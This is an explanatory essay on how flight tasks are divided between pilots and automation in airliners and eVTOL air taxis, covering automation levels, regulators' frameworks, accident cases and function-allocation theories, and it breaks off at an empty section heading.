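# Dividing work between pilots and automation in highly automated aircraft, and how to test the division

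## What pilots and automation do in flight

Function allocation is the design decision about which human or machine does each task in a flight. On a modern airliner, the pilots typically steer by hand for a few minutes after take-off and before landing. In between, they give instructions to machines, watch the results and decide what to do next. Designers of electric air taxis intend to give computers a larger share of the work. Some proposals for airliners, known as extended minimum-crew operations, would leave one pilot at the controls during cruise while the other rests.

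### The work of a flight

Pilots or automation must control the aircraft's speed and attitude (the direction its nose points and the angle of its wings), keep it on its flight path, and navigate to the destination. They must also manage the engines, fuel, electrical power and cabin pressure, and monitor weather, terrain and other aircraft. The crew talks to air traffic control. At several points, someone has to decide whether to continue, wait, turn back or land somewhere else.

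The General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA), a trade body, divides this work into 13 categories of pilot skill. *Stick and rudder not required* (Head, 2020) describes a range from aircraft handling and navigation, where machines already did better than people, to decision making, where people still had an advantage. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), also starts from tasks. Its *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) treats automation as a property of particular tasks and rejects the phrase "autonomous aircraft" as too broad for setting requirements. On an airliner, for example, the autopilot can fly the aircraft while a pilot answers the radio.

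### Loops within loops

Engineers describe aircraft control as a set of nested feedback loops. Each loop gets a target from the loop outside it, compares a measurement with that target, and acts to reduce the difference.

Suppose a crosswind has pushed an airliner a kilometre to the right of its route. The navigation loop compares the aircraft's position with the planned track and sets a heading ten degrees further left. The guidance loop turns that heading error into a bank angle, say 15 degrees. The innermost loop moves the ailerons, the hinged surfaces on the wings, until the aircraft reaches that angle, and keeps making small corrections for gusts. In the mission loop, which surrounds the other three, someone considers whether the aircraft should still fly to its planned destination.

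The innermost loop may need several corrections a second, while the mission loop may need only one decision per flight. This difference in pace affects how easily a pilot can take over. A pilot whose navigation computer fails can usually ask a controller for headings and carry on. But if the innermost loop fails on an aircraft that is unstable without it, the pilot may have almost no time, and possibly no means, to save the flight.

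### A short history of cockpit automation

Automation began with the innermost loop in 1912, when Lawrence Sperry developed a gyroscopic stabiliser that held an aeroplane steady. Two years later, as Kearney recounts in *Five Top Flight Deck Innovations*, Sperry and an engineer climbed out onto the wing in front of a Paris audience while the aircraft flew itself. Later autopilots could also hold a heading or an altitude that the pilot had set, and after the Second World War they could track radio beams towards a runway. Today's autopilots use servos, small motors that move the linkages to the control surfaces. Jet crews often engage the autopilot shortly after take-off and disengage it on final approach, according to AOPA, a US pilots' association.

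Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) groups jet airliners into four generations by their technology. The first, from 1952, had dials, gauges and early automatic flight systems. The second, from 1964, had more elaborate autopilots, and autothrottles that hold speed by adjusting engine thrust. In the third, from 1980, electronic displays replaced many of the dials, and the flight management system took over much of the navigation. This computer stores the route, calculates the aircraft's position and sends targets to the autopilot. With it, automation could control an entire flight, as Rudisill explains in *Crew/Automation Interaction in Space Transportation Systems*, and the lighter workload let airlines reduce the flight deck crew from three to two. Current airliners also automate routine tasks such as engine starting, navigation radio tuning and cabin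 pressurisation, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

The fourth generation returned to the innermost loop in 1988, when the Airbus A320 brought digital fly-by-wire into airline service. Fly-by-wire, also called indirect flight control, replaces the mechanical linkage between the pilot's stick and the control surfaces. A computer interprets the pilot's inputs and sends electrical signals to actuators at the surfaces, as Haworth, Feary and colleagues (2024) explain in *Advancing Electric Propulsion Aircraft Evaluation for Urban Air Mobility*. Aviation Week's *100 Top Technologies* dates the first flight of a digital system with no mechanical backup to 1972, on a NASA research jet.

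An autopilot flies in place of the pilot, who can switch it off, whereas indirect flight control always operates between the pilot's controls and the control surfaces, even when the pilot is flying "manually". It also makes envelope protection possible, which is a set of software limits that keep the aircraft within its safe range of speeds and angles. A pilot who pulls the stick fully back gets the steepest angle to the airflow that the software allows, which is short of a stall. But the software cannot supply energy that the aircraft lacks. At the Habsheim airshow in 1988, an A320 crew, confident in the protection, made a low, slow pass, and the aircraft lost energy and flew into trees.

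It is hard to say how much of the safety improvement since then comes from these devices. Airbus counts 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights for fourth-generation jets and 0.14 for third-generation jets in the ten years to 2025. It credits fly-by-wire with a 91 per cent fall in the rate of fatal accidents from loss of control in flight. The 91 per cent figure averages over the whole service life of each generation, so the older jets' total includes accidents from the 1980s, when flying was more dangerous for other reasons too. Airbus, whose own aircraft made 79 per cent of fourth-generation flights in 2025, also credits regulation, training and safety culture. The figures are good evidence that all these changes together made flying safer, but weak evidence for the effect of any one of them.

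### Who acts and who answers

As these systems spread, pilots moved from direct control towards supervisory control, in which they direct and monitor a machine that does the moment-to-moment control. For example, a pilot selects 10,000 feet, watches the autopilot climb and checks that it levels off. This takes less physical effort, but the pilot has to know exactly what the machine will do with an instruction. In 1992 an A320 approached Strasbourg with "3.3" on its autopilot display. In the usual mode that meant a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, or roughly 1,000 feet a minute. The autopilot was in another mode, in which it meant 3,300 feet a minute, and the aircraft crashed, killing 87 people. Rudisill adds that late instructions from air traffic control had forced the crew to reprogram the flight computer at night and in poor weather.

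An agent has authority over a function if it carries the function out, and responsibility if it is answerable for the outcome. In cruise, the autopilot has authority over altitude, but the captain has responsibility if the aircraft strays from its assigned level. Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, in *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, call this split an authority–responsibility mismatch and point out that it gives the responsible agent the new task of monitoring the other one. Their example is an automatic hover mode for air taxis. If the mode engages by itself below a certain ground speed, the pilot no longer has to fly the hover but may have to keep checking the displays to know what the aircraft is doing.

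The terms "accountability" and "responsibility" are not always used in the same way. *Roles and Responsibilities for Operational Control*, a white paper by Blanks, Cook and colleagues for the standards body ASTM, reserves "accountability" for the duty to answer for an action and uses "responsibility" for the duty to see a task through. It also separates control from command. Automation may do all the steering, but under US rules only the pilot in command may depart from regulations in an in-flight emergency, and that pilot must be able to explain why.

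An off-nominal condition is any situation outside the planned course of a flight, such as a failure, unexpected traffic or a landing pad blocked by another aircraft. An intervention is a pilot's act of overriding, correcting or taking over from automation. For example, an air taxi pilot who finds the landing pad blocked intervenes by canceling the automatic landing and climbing away.

Pilots can intervene too late because automation hides the need to act. In 1985 an engine on a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power while the autopilot was flying. The autopilot compensated, so the crew had little sign of trouble until it reached the limits of its control and the aircraft fell into a dive. The pilot eventually disengaged the automation and recovered. Designers can also expect too much of pilots. Head reports that the Boeing 737 MAX was approved on the assumption that pilots would respond correctly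 within four seconds to any failure of MCAS, software that could push the nose down. In two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly while other alerts added to the confusion, and 346 people died.

### The winged eVTOL aircraft

An eVTOL aircraft is an electric aircraft that takes off and lands vertically. Many designs have wings, because in forward flight a wing carries weight for much less power than rotors need. In the lift-plus-cruise layout, one set of rotors lifts the aircraft and a separate propeller pushes it along. The NASA concept that Haworth and colleagues describe has eight lifting rotors, one pusher propeller, two ailerons, an elevator and a rudder. It weighs about 6,000 pounds (2,700 kilograms), has a wingspan of 47 feet (14 metres) and can fly 50 nautical miles. It passes through four overlapping kinds of flight:

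| Airspeed in knots | What holds the aircraft up |
|---|---|
| 0–20 | The rotors; the airframe has little effect |
| 15–40 | Mainly the rotors; air flowing over the airframe begins to matter |
| 30–100 | Mainly the wing, with some help from the rotors |
| 90–120 | The wing alone; the rotors stand still |

As the aircraft slows to land, it moves up this table from the last row to the first. At a fixed angle to the airflow, a wing's lift varies with the square of airspeed, so a wing that carries the full weight at 100 knots carries only a quarter of it at 50 knots, and the rotors must supply the rest. Raising the nose increases the wing's lift, but only up to the angle at which the wing stalls. The ailerons, elevator and rudder also weaken as the air over them slows, so the rotors have to take over steering as well as lift. A pilot doing all this by hand would have to coordinate 13 separate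 devices while also trying to reach the landing spot.

Wind makes this worse because the wing responds to motion through the air, while the landing pad is fixed to the ground. An aircraft hovering motionless over its pad in a 17-knot headwind has 17 knots of airspeed, which is in the range where the first two rows of the table overlap. What the controls command may also change during the descent. In control schemes that Neogi and colleagues describe, the pilot's sideways input commands a roll rate or a bank angle at higher speeds and a sideways velocity near the hover. Haworth and colleagues concluded from simulator trials that such changes are always risky in a crosswind.

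Indirect flight control is common across the industry, and most of these aircraft need it. They spread their thrust over many small electric motors, as many as 18 on some designs, and only a computer can make the dozens of adjustments a second that keep the aircraft steady.

### Simplified vehicle operations

If a computer must stabilise the aircraft anyway, the pilot might need less training. This is the idea behind simplified vehicle operations, which use automation to reduce the skills and knowledge a pilot must acquire to fly safely. The US Department of Transportation (2024) compares the approach to the automatic gearbox, which spared drivers from learning to use a clutch. Carl Dietrich, who chaired GAMA's subcommittee on the subject, told Business Aviation Insider (2020) that it would free pilots for "executive-level decisions".

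One reason to automate is to save money. Head cites a McKinsey estimate that a piloted air taxi could cost up to twice as much per passenger-seat-kilometre as one without a pilot. Cheaper training would narrow the gap while pilots remain. Dietrich also cites safety. By his figures, pilots of small aeroplanes and helicopters fatally lose control about once every 100,000 flight hours, and training has not meaningfully reduced the rate.

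Easier handling does not by itself justify less training. Manufacturers have usually built automation that switches itself off when it detects a fault and leaves the pilot to fly, because that is simpler and cheaper than adding backup systems. A pilot of such an aircraft needs all the old skills and must also understand the automation well enough to work out what has failed. Dietrich accepts this and proposes redundant systems that fail only about once in a billion flight hours, though he concedes that they are expensive. GAMA itself sets the condition that a machine responsible for a function must perform it more reliably than a comparable human pilot.

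NASA researchers doubt the name. In *Aerospace Cognitive Engineering Lab (ACEL) Automation Enabled Pilot (AEP) Series*, Feary, Kaneshige and colleagues argue that the industry has so far simplified only vehicle control, and that nobody has yet agreed what eVTOL operations will look like. The gearbox comparison supports their argument, because an automatic gearbox takes over one inner task and leaves the driver to deal with traffic, weather and the route. Unlike a driver whose gearbox fails, a pilot hovering above a city cannot pull over.

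### Why the question is pressing now

All currently proposed eVTOL designs use indirect flight control, and their makers intend them to fly with one pilot or none, low over dense cities and closer together than aircraft fly today. Neogi and colleagues contrast this with the rules for approving aircraft, which implicitly assume that a pilot uses the aircraft as a tool and is responsible for operating it safely. One US rule for large aeroplanes requires equipment that lets the crew intervene "in a manner appropriate to the task". If the computer controlling an air taxi's eight rotors has a catastrophic fault, the pilot may be unable to do anything useful.

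Pilots have also had to handle events that no designer foresaw. Neogi and colleagues report that 55 per cent of major incidents in which pilots averted a possible catastrophe involved an equipment malfunction, and that in more than 45 per cent of those cases no checklist or procedure covered the malfunction. Because the figures include only successful rescues, they do not measure how often pilots succeed when they have to improvise.

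The FAA likewise leaves unforeseen conditions to the pilot, but acknowledges that the pilot may find them difficult or impossible to manage once a task is fully autonomous. Plans for one person to oversee several aircraft would make it even harder to rely on the pilot in this way. The agency also says that no method yet exists for determining which knowledge and skills a pilot of a highly automated aircraft could safely do without.

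## How the pilot's duties change from stage to stage

Deciding which skills a pilot can do without requires first describing what the pilot still does while a particular machine is running. NASA researchers found the existing descriptions too coarse for the variety of air taxi designs. In *Evaluation of Novel eVTOL Aircraft Automation Concepts*, Feary, Kaneshige and colleagues therefore developed the Pilot-Automation Interaction framework, which covers the pilot's commands, the devices used to give them and the displays. It ranks the commands in eight levels, from 0, where the pilot controls each axis of the aircraft, to 7, where the aircraft needs no human.

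A level describes what the aircraft is doing at a given moment, which may be less than it can do. When a pilot flying by hand at level 0 engages the autopilot, the aircraft moves to level 2, and it returns to level 0 when the pilot disengages the autopilot. The numbering has changed since December 2022, when Feary presented seven levels in *NASA Automation Enabled Pilot (AEP) AEP-1 Study*, with path command as number 3. NASA later inserted manoeuvre command below it, so path command is now number 4.

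### Within the loop: levels 0 and 1

Shish, in *eVTOL Aircraft and Automation*, groups the levels by the human's position relative to the control loop. In the lowest group, the human is "within the loop". The glossary of AIA's *Initial Advanced Air Mobility Operations* (2023), an industry paper, defines this as always being in direct control of the automation.

At level 0, axis control, the pilot uses the stick, levers and pedals to command pitch, roll, yaw, vertical thrust and forward thrust, and also has to deal with the side effects. On NASA's lift-plus-cruise concept, the pusher propeller sits four feet (1.2 metres) above the centre of gravity, so adding forward thrust pushes the nose down. The elevator can correct this quickly at cruising speed, but near the hover the correction has to come from the lifting rotors, which respond slowly. Slowing down also reduces the wing's lift, so the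 aircraft may sink when the pilot only meant to decelerate.

At level 1, vector control, the pilot asks for a speed and a direction, and the computer works out which rotors and surfaces to move. When the pilot asks for less speed, the computer slows the aircraft and adds rotor thrust as the wing loses lift. The pilot still steers continuously and has to learn how the sidestick's effect changes with speed, which NASA (2024) calls a significant learning challenge.

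### On the loop: levels 2 to 4

A human "on the loop" supervises and actively monitors the automation and can take full control at will. At level 2, target command, the pilot sets one target at a time for each direction of motion, such as an altitude, a speed or a heading. At level 3, manoeuvre command, the automation links targets into a sequence, such as a holding pattern or an approach. At level 4, path command, the automation can also optimise the route according to the pilot's preferences, such as using the least battery charge, and in some systems replan it to avoid a hazard such as a storm.

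Two hover aids that NASA built for a later simulator study show how setting a target changes the pilot's work. *An Examination of Powered-Lift Aircraft Operations in Urban Areas*, by Feary, Kaneshige and colleagues, describes both. The first slows the aircraft automatically and displays where it will stop. This prediction is relative to the surrounding air, so a change of wind moves the stopping point, and the pilot has to watch for drift and correct it. The second adjusts the deceleration to arrive at a fixed latitude and longitude, and it snaps the target to a nearby waypoint so that the pilot doesn't have to place it exactly. The pilot still has to check that the aircraft is heading for the right pad.

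### Over the loop: level 5 and above

At level 5, task management, the aircraft handles a whole phase of flight with minimal human involvement, including any hazards it meets. Shish calls the human's position here "over the loop". In *Examining the Changing Roles and Responsibilities of Humans in Envisioned Future In-Time*, Prinzel, Ellis and colleagues score automation from 0 to 3 on how well it monitors for risks, assesses them and mitigates them. Automation with a human on the loop scores 2, 2 and 1, and automation with a human over the loop scores 3, 3 and 2. These scores are notional and don't measure any real system. In both cases, though, Prinzel and colleagues assume that the automation is worse at mitigating risks than at monitoring for them or assessing them, so mitigation falls partly to the human.

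Shish puts the last two levels in a separate group. At level 6, mission management, the aircraft completes its flights without human involvement unless something unplanned happens, so one person can supervise several aircraft. If the supervisor takes control of one of them, that aircraft drops to a lower level. At level 7, full automation, the aircraft also handles unplanned events, and its designers need not provide a way for people to intervene in real time.

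### EASA's levels and the maturity levels

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) ranks artificial intelligence systems by how much authority they have. Under its 2024 guidance, a Level 1 system informs or advises, and the human makes every decision and carries out every action. A Level 2 system can choose and carry out actions, but the human oversees it and can override it at any time. At Level 2A the human and the system follow a fixed division of tasks, and at Level 2B they can reassign tasks as they go. EASA's example of 2B is a descent in which the system manages speed with the throttle and airbrakes while the pilot manages attitude and trim. At Level 3 the system has full authority, with a human monitoring it remotely (3A) or no human involved (3B).

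The 2024 document gave no detailed guidance for Level 3. EASA (2026) addressed Level 3 in a proposed new issue, published in June, which covers operations where the human is remote or absent. According to a blog summary, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a 3A supervisor would intervene only when the system raises an alert, and an independent oversight system could also replace a human monitor. If that is right, the 3A supervisor is on call rather than watching continuously. This is less tiring, but it works only if the system detects its own problems.

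EASA's levels match NASA's only loosely. EASA's Level 2 could cover anything from NASA's target command to its task management, while 3A resembles mission management and 3B resembles full automation. An ordinary autopilot operates at NASA's level 2 but has no place in EASA's scheme, because it follows rules that engineers wrote out in code and so is not AI. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes software from Kairós Aeroespacial that helps crews compare options and identify uncertainty while the pilot makes the decisions. By that description it belongs at EASA's Level 1, but it does not change the aircraft's NASA level because it does not operate the controls.

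EASA calls Level 2 "human-AI teaming". The FAA tells designers to avoid words such as "teaming" and "assistant", because treating a tool as a person can mislead pilots about what it can do. EASA partly accepts this point. It uses the term "shared situation awareness" for pilot and machine, but notes that the machine has only a representation of the situation.

NASA's urban air mobility maturity levels rate a whole transport system on a scale that runs from 1 to 6. At level 1, aircraft are in late certification testing and demonstration flights. At level 4, hundreds of air taxis are over a city at once, and at level 6, air taxis are an everyday means of transport. In December 2022, Feary put the state of powered-lift aircraft, which take off vertically and cruise on a wing, at 0.5. One such aircraft, the AW609 tilt-rotor, was in late-stage certification, which corresponds to level 1.

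Prinzel and colleagues expect the human role to change as the system grows, from a pilot flying a simplified vehicle to a remote manager and then a remote supervisor. Automation level and maturity level can still rise separately. A pilotless aircraft on a single demonstration route would have a high automation level but a low maturity level, and a busy network with a pilot in every air taxi would have the reverse.

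### A blocked landing pad

Suppose an air taxi is approaching a landing pad at 70 knots when another aircraft taxis onto the pad. NASA's later simulator study included this kind of conflict, on an approach designed to slow by 2.5 knots every second. In still air, an air taxi slowing at that rate stops after 28 seconds and about 500 metres, so the pilot or the automation has less than 28 seconds to notice the other aircraft, decide to go around (break off the landing and climb away) and do it.

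NASA's levels specify how the aircraft is controlled, but below level 5 they do not specify who watches the pad. The table assumes that the aircraft has sensors to watch the pad at levels 5 and 6 but not at levels 1 and 3, and that a pilot is on board except at level 6.

| Stage | Who flies the approach | Who notices | Who decides to go around | Who carries it out | Who is answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
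| Vector control (1) | Pilot, through the computer | Pilot | Pilot | Pilot, by commanding a climb | Pilot |
| Manoeuvre command (3) | Automation | Pilot | Pilot | Automation, when the pilot selects a go-around | Pilot |
| Task management (5) | Automation | Automation, with the pilot as a check | Automation, unless the pilot overrides it | Automation | Pilot |
| Mission management (6) | Automation | Automation, which alerts a remote supervisor | Automation; the supervisor chooses where to land instead | Automation | Unsettled |

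At level 1 the pilot is steering towards the pad and is likely to be looking at it. At level 3 the pilot may be looking at a display when the other aircraft moves. The pilot then has to look up, understand the situation and select the go-around, and must know how the automation will fly it. If the pilot takes the stick instead, the aircraft returns to level 1 or 0, and the pilot has to start steering without having been doing so a moment earlier.

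At level 5, the pilot's task is to detect when the automation has missed something. Suppose the system is designed to break off an approach at least ten seconds before landing. A pilot who sees a blocked landing pad 20 seconds out cannot tell whether the sensors have missed the obstacle or the system is about to respond. Waiting until the ten-second mark to find out uses half the remaining time. Overriding at once is safer on this flight, but a pilot who always does so is making the decision that the designers meant to automate.

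Under the FAA's framework, the manufacturer is responsible for building a system that performs its intended function, but the pilot is still responsible for conducting the flight safely with the systems on board. That responsibility is hard to fulfil if the pilot has no practical way to judge whether the sensors are working.

The remote supervisor at level 6 may be attending to another aircraft when the alert arrives. The go-around cannot wait, so the aircraft does it alone, and the supervisor then has to find out how much battery charge remains and which other pads are free. If the aircraft also chose the new pad, it would need the authority to do so. The World Economic Forum's *When machines can make mid-flight decisions, who gives AI the authority* (2026) raises this issue. It is also unclear who would be responsible for a bad choice. EASA (2026), in a paper for a September conference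 of aviation authorities, lists "who remains responsible" under advanced automation among the questions for regulators to ask.

### One aircraft at several levels

A single automation level describes an aircraft poorly when its functions are automated to different degrees. A pilot can steer by hand while an autothrottle holds the speed, which is level 0 for direction and level 2 for speed. In the blocked-pad example, an aircraft could fly the approach at level 3 and have a level 5 system for avoiding other traffic in the air, and the pilot could not tell from either level who is watching the pad.

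The FAA's task-by-task approach avoids this problem. It has four categories:

| Category | Can automation do the task? | Must the pilot monitor it? | Can the pilot do the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | No, it only helps | Yes | Yes |
| Supervised | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alternative | Yes, though perhaps not in all conditions | No | Yes |
| Autonomous | Yes, in all conditions | No | No |

This scheme specifies whether the pilot has to keep checking the system, which NASA's levels leave out. Two air taxis may both fly an approach at level 3, but if one system is supervised and the other is alternative, only the pilot with the supervised system has to keep checking it. The other pilot can attend to traffic or weather, provided the aircraft stays within the conditions its system can handle.

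When each task is classified separately, a pilot with 20 automated tasks in different categories has to remember which ones need watching and how they affect one another. The FAA warns that this complexity can itself become a significant risk, because the pilot has to predict, early enough to intervene, what all the systems will do together. It suggests combining the automated tasks into a few high-level ones. That would bring back something like NASA's levels, this time as a way to design the aircraft.

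### What is left for the human

Moving up the scale removes work from the pilot, but the work that remains can be harder. Prinzel and colleagues point out that a human outside the loop has to stay vigilant for rare exceptions, and that handling one takes enough time and a deep understanding of the system. Training can provide that understanding, but the understanding fades without regular use, and the human gets less practice as the automation works better.

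Getting the right information to remote crews is also difficult. In early NASA tests of traffic management for drones, which Prinzel and colleagues summarise, missing details made it harder for crews to understand the situation. Crews needed more information in more complex environments, but then received too many messages to read. Some also had to convert between units of measurement. A pilot on board an air taxi can look out of the window at the blocked pad, whereas a remote supervisor depends on the information the designers chose to send.

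Feary and colleagues expect displays to shrink or disappear only for fully automated functions. Where humans and machines share a function, the human may need more display support than before. They suggest displays that show where the aircraft is about to go, to make up for the delay that comes with supervising instead of steering. If they are right, the middle stages of automation may be the most demanding for the human.

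Less automation would not necessarily be safer. The FAA credits automation with reducing loss of control, mid-air collisions and crashes into terrain, though it notes that automation may reduce workload in normal operations and increase it when something fails. Whether a higher level of automation is an improvement depends on how often the automation needs human intervention and whether a human can intervene in time, neither of which NASA's level numbers measure.

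### Where current aircraft stand

Airliners spend most of each flight at level 3, under the control of the flight management system. Systems with a model of the aircraft's performance offer part of level 4. The aircraft is at level 2 when the crew enters a new altitude on the autopilot panel, and a conventional jet returns to level 0 when a pilot flies it by hand.

Some small aeroplanes cover a much wider range of levels. The FAA first approved Garmin's Autoland in 2020, for a single-engine Piper. A pilot may fly that aeroplane by hand at level 0, but if the pilot is incapacitated, a passenger can press a button and the system chooses an airport, flies there and lands. In that one emergency, it operates near the top of the scale. Prinzel and colleagues foresee a similar role for air taxi passengers, who could act in an emergency but would otherwise have no part in the flight.

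Joby, Archer and Beta designed their first eVTOL aircraft for a pilot on board. Indirect flight control makes level 1 possible, and hover and autopilot functions add level 2. NASA built its simulated aircraft around these levels. The eleven pilots in its later study, three of them from eVTOL companies, considered the controls well aligned with the industry's current and future designs. Feary and colleagues expected regulators to approve the first aircraft only for flight in good visibility, where the pilot is responsible for seeing and avoiding other traffic. These pilots would therefore steer much less than a helicopter pilot but would need to look outside just as much.

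Wisk, a Boeing subsidiary, has designed its four-seat air taxi for level 6, with no pilot on board and supervisors on the ground. In October 2023, China's regulator certified a pilotless two-seater, the EHang EH216-S. It follows pre-set routes while staff at a ground station monitor it, so it also fits level 6 best. It ranks above a long-haul airliner on NASA's scale, although its flights are short and the airliner's crew may have to deal with storms, diversions and a sick passenger in one night.

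## Theories of who should do what

An automation level shows how a designer has divided the work, but not why, or whether another division would have been safer. Theories of function allocation are meant to answer those questions, and a small cockpit task helps to compare them. Suppose an airliner is descending at 1,500 feet a minute and air traffic control has cleared it down to 10,000 feet. A pilot or the automation has to stop the descent there. Otherwise, the aircraft will be 1,000 feet too low 40 seconds later, and 1,000 feet is often all that separates it from the traffic below.

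### Give each task to the better performer

The oldest of these rules goes back to Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951), in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, a research plan by ten psychologists. They compared people with the machines of their day:

| People were better at | Machines were better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly and applying force smoothly and precisely |
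| Perceiving patterns | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising | Storing information briefly and then erasing it completely |
| Storing large amounts of information for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
| Inductive reasoning | Doing many things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

This rule assigns the level-off to the machine because the task is routine and benefits from quick, precise control. Fitts and colleagues cite flight experiments in which disoriented pilots started correcting the aircraft an average of 1.55 seconds after seeing their instruments. An autopilot would respond much faster.

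The table became known as the Fitts list and is now dated. Its authors warned that they could not foresee what machines would be able to do. Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues (2025), staff of the US nuclear regulator, point out in *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role* that newer systems sometimes match or exceed people at tasks once considered uniquely human. They add that the list never gave designers a systematic way to divide the work of a complex system. As machines improve, designers who follow the rule assign them more and more tasks, without having to consider the job that remains for the pilot.

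Much of that remaining job is monitoring, and readers disagree about what the 1951 report concluded about it. Neogi and colleagues cite it as describing people as "poor passive monitors, not poor monitors generally". The chapter's summary makes the broader claim that "men, on the whole, are poor monitors", but the reasoning behind it is closer to Neogi and colleagues' reading. Fitts and colleagues argue from tasks with long stretches of inactivity, in which people get bored and sometimes fall asleep. They allow that people might be the more dependable monitors in special cases, and they list their claim among the hypotheses that researchers should test. The report therefore supports a warning about passive monitoring but is weak evidence for a fixed limit on human ability.

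Fitts and colleagues also recommended that machines monitor people. For example, they suggested equipment that would prevent a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of airspace. They wanted human work to be active and interesting, and warned that pilots who relied too much on the autopilot might lose manual skill. A designer following that advice might have the pilot fly the level-off while an altitude alert monitors them, which is the reverse of what one would conclude from the table alone.

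### Automate what can be automated

Another approach is to automate as much as possible and leave the rest to the crew. Schutte, Goodrich and Williams, in *Synergistic Allocation of Flight Expertise on the Flight Deck (SAFEdeck)*, call this machine-based allocation. Unlike the Fitts rule, it gives a task to the machine whenever the machine can do it adequately, even if a person would do it better. The tasks left to the pilot tend to be difficult and largely unrelated to one another.

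The classic objection comes from the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) in *Ironies of Automation*, which is mainly about industrial plants but includes some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge starts with designers who consider operators unreliable and try to eliminate them, but still leave them the tasks that the designers "cannot think how to automate". These tasks include monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails.

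Suppose the autopilot has levelled an airliner at 10,000 feet and ice begins to form on the wings. The autopilot raises the nose to make up for the lost lift, so the altitude stays steady and the crew sees little change. Eventually the autopilot reaches its limits and disconnects. The pilot then has to hand-fly an aircraft that is close to a stall and handles unlike any they have flown recently.

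Bainbridge identified each part of this problem. Automatic control can hide a failure by correcting for it, as it did on the China Airlines 747 in 1985. Manual skill fades without use, especially the sense of how far and when to move a control. An operator who is out of practice may overcorrect, and then cannot tell whether the system is faulty or the correction was clumsy. Operators also need to know what the system has been doing. In manually controlled plants, some came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to find out, whereas the pilot in the icing case has seconds. A takeover also calls for more skill than normal operation, because it usually means that something is wrong.

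If people cannot monitor automation for rare faults for long, an alarm can do it, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. A computer may also use more information than a person can, and faster, so nobody can check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Even that takes expertise. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates Bainbridge's point that an unskilled monitor would not know what to look for.

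Bainbridge's remedies include regular hands-on control, simulator practice and automation that fails obviously. For failures that leave only a few seconds to respond, she thought a reliable automatic response was necessary, and that nobody should build a process without one if the consequences of failure were unacceptable. Her example of such a fast process was a nuclear reactor "rather than an aircraft". But an eVTOL aircraft that loses its innermost control loop near the ground also leaves only a few seconds, so her requirement applies to it too.

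Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" argues from earlier studies and does not measure whether leaving people the tasks that designers cannot automate makes a system more dangerous overall. Airliners have become much safer as designers have automated more of the flying. The paper is better evidence that the remaining accidents are likely to occur in rare events that the automation cannot handle and the crew has seldom practised.

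### Divide the task into stages

Both rules treat the level-off as a single task. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides tasks into four stages of information processing, and a designer can automate each stage to a different degree. The table applies these stages to the level-off and to airliners' collision avoidance system.

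| Stage | Levelling off at 10,000 feet | Avoiding a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Machine measures the altitude | Machine detects the other aircraft |
| Analysing information | Machine compares the altitude with the target | Machine predicts how close the two will pass |
| Deciding what to do | Controller and crew choose the altitude; machine chooses when to start levelling off | Machine selects a climb or a descent |
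| Carrying out the action | Machine | Pilot on most airliners, autopilot on some |

The model also includes a ten-point scale, unrelated to NASA's eight levels, for how much the machine does in choosing and carrying out an action. At level 1 the machine offers no help. At level 4 it suggests one option, at level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto. At level 7 it acts and then informs the person, and at level 10 it acts on its own and ignores the person. A collision avoidance system that tells the pilot to climb is at level 4 for choosing the action, but airline pilots must normally follow the instruction, so they have less choice than the scale implies.

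To use the model, a designer picks a provisional level of automation for each stage and considers how it would affect the person's workload, situation awareness, trust in the machine and skill. The designer then considers how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong decision or action would do, and revises the levels. Parasuraman and colleagues were more willing to recommend high automation for gathering and analysing information than for risky decisions, because a person who no longer makes a decision may be unable to take over when the machine fails. They made an exception for emergencies that leave a person no time to respond.

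An experiment with a weapons task gives this advice some support. In Hancock's (2013) *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, twelve pilots flew a simulator while a computer found and identified targets. The pilots responded faster to warnings on other instruments when they released the weapon themselves than when the computer also released it.

The stages depend on one another more than they appear to in the table. A pilot who has neither gathered nor analysed the information may have little basis for a decision, even if the design formally reserves it for the pilot. Automating the early stages is safe only if the displays give the pilot enough understanding to disagree with the automation's output.

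### What automation does to the work

Sidney Dekker and David Woods objected to treating allocation as a choice between a person and a machine. In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (2002), they argued that lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at" (MABA-MABA) rest on a false assumption of substitution, namely that a designer can move a task from a person to a machine without changing the rest of the work.

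Dekker and Woods concluded that automation creates new human strengths and weaknesses, and that designers should ask how people and machines will work together. For example, a pilot who levels off by hand from a descent to 10,000 feet watches the altimeter and eases the nose up. With an autopilot, the pilot enters the altitude, checks that the autopilot is in a mode that will stop there, and watches to see that it does. The pilot no longer risks flying through 10,000 feet after a moment's distraction, but can now enter 11,000 by mistake or select the wrong mode. The crew at Strasbourg in 1992 crashed after selecting the wrong mode, an error no pilot flying by hand could make.

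Studies that Schutte and colleagues cite found that automation reduced pilots' physical workload but increased their mental workload. Neogi and colleagues make the related criticism that substitution rules treat human abilities as fixed whatever the design, and offer no theory of why people perform well or badly. A pilot may miss a mode change because of poor vigilance, or because the display showed the change in small letters in a corner. The designer can fix the display without reassigning any task.

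Automation can take over some tasks and leave the pilot little to do. Airline crews rarely have to think about cabin pressure, because the system regulates it and warns them if it fails. The substitution critique applies most strongly to tasks that the pilot has to set up, supervise or take back. Dekker and Woods explain why comparing abilities cannot settle who should fly the level-off, but they do not provide a rule for deciding.

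### Start from why a pilot is on board

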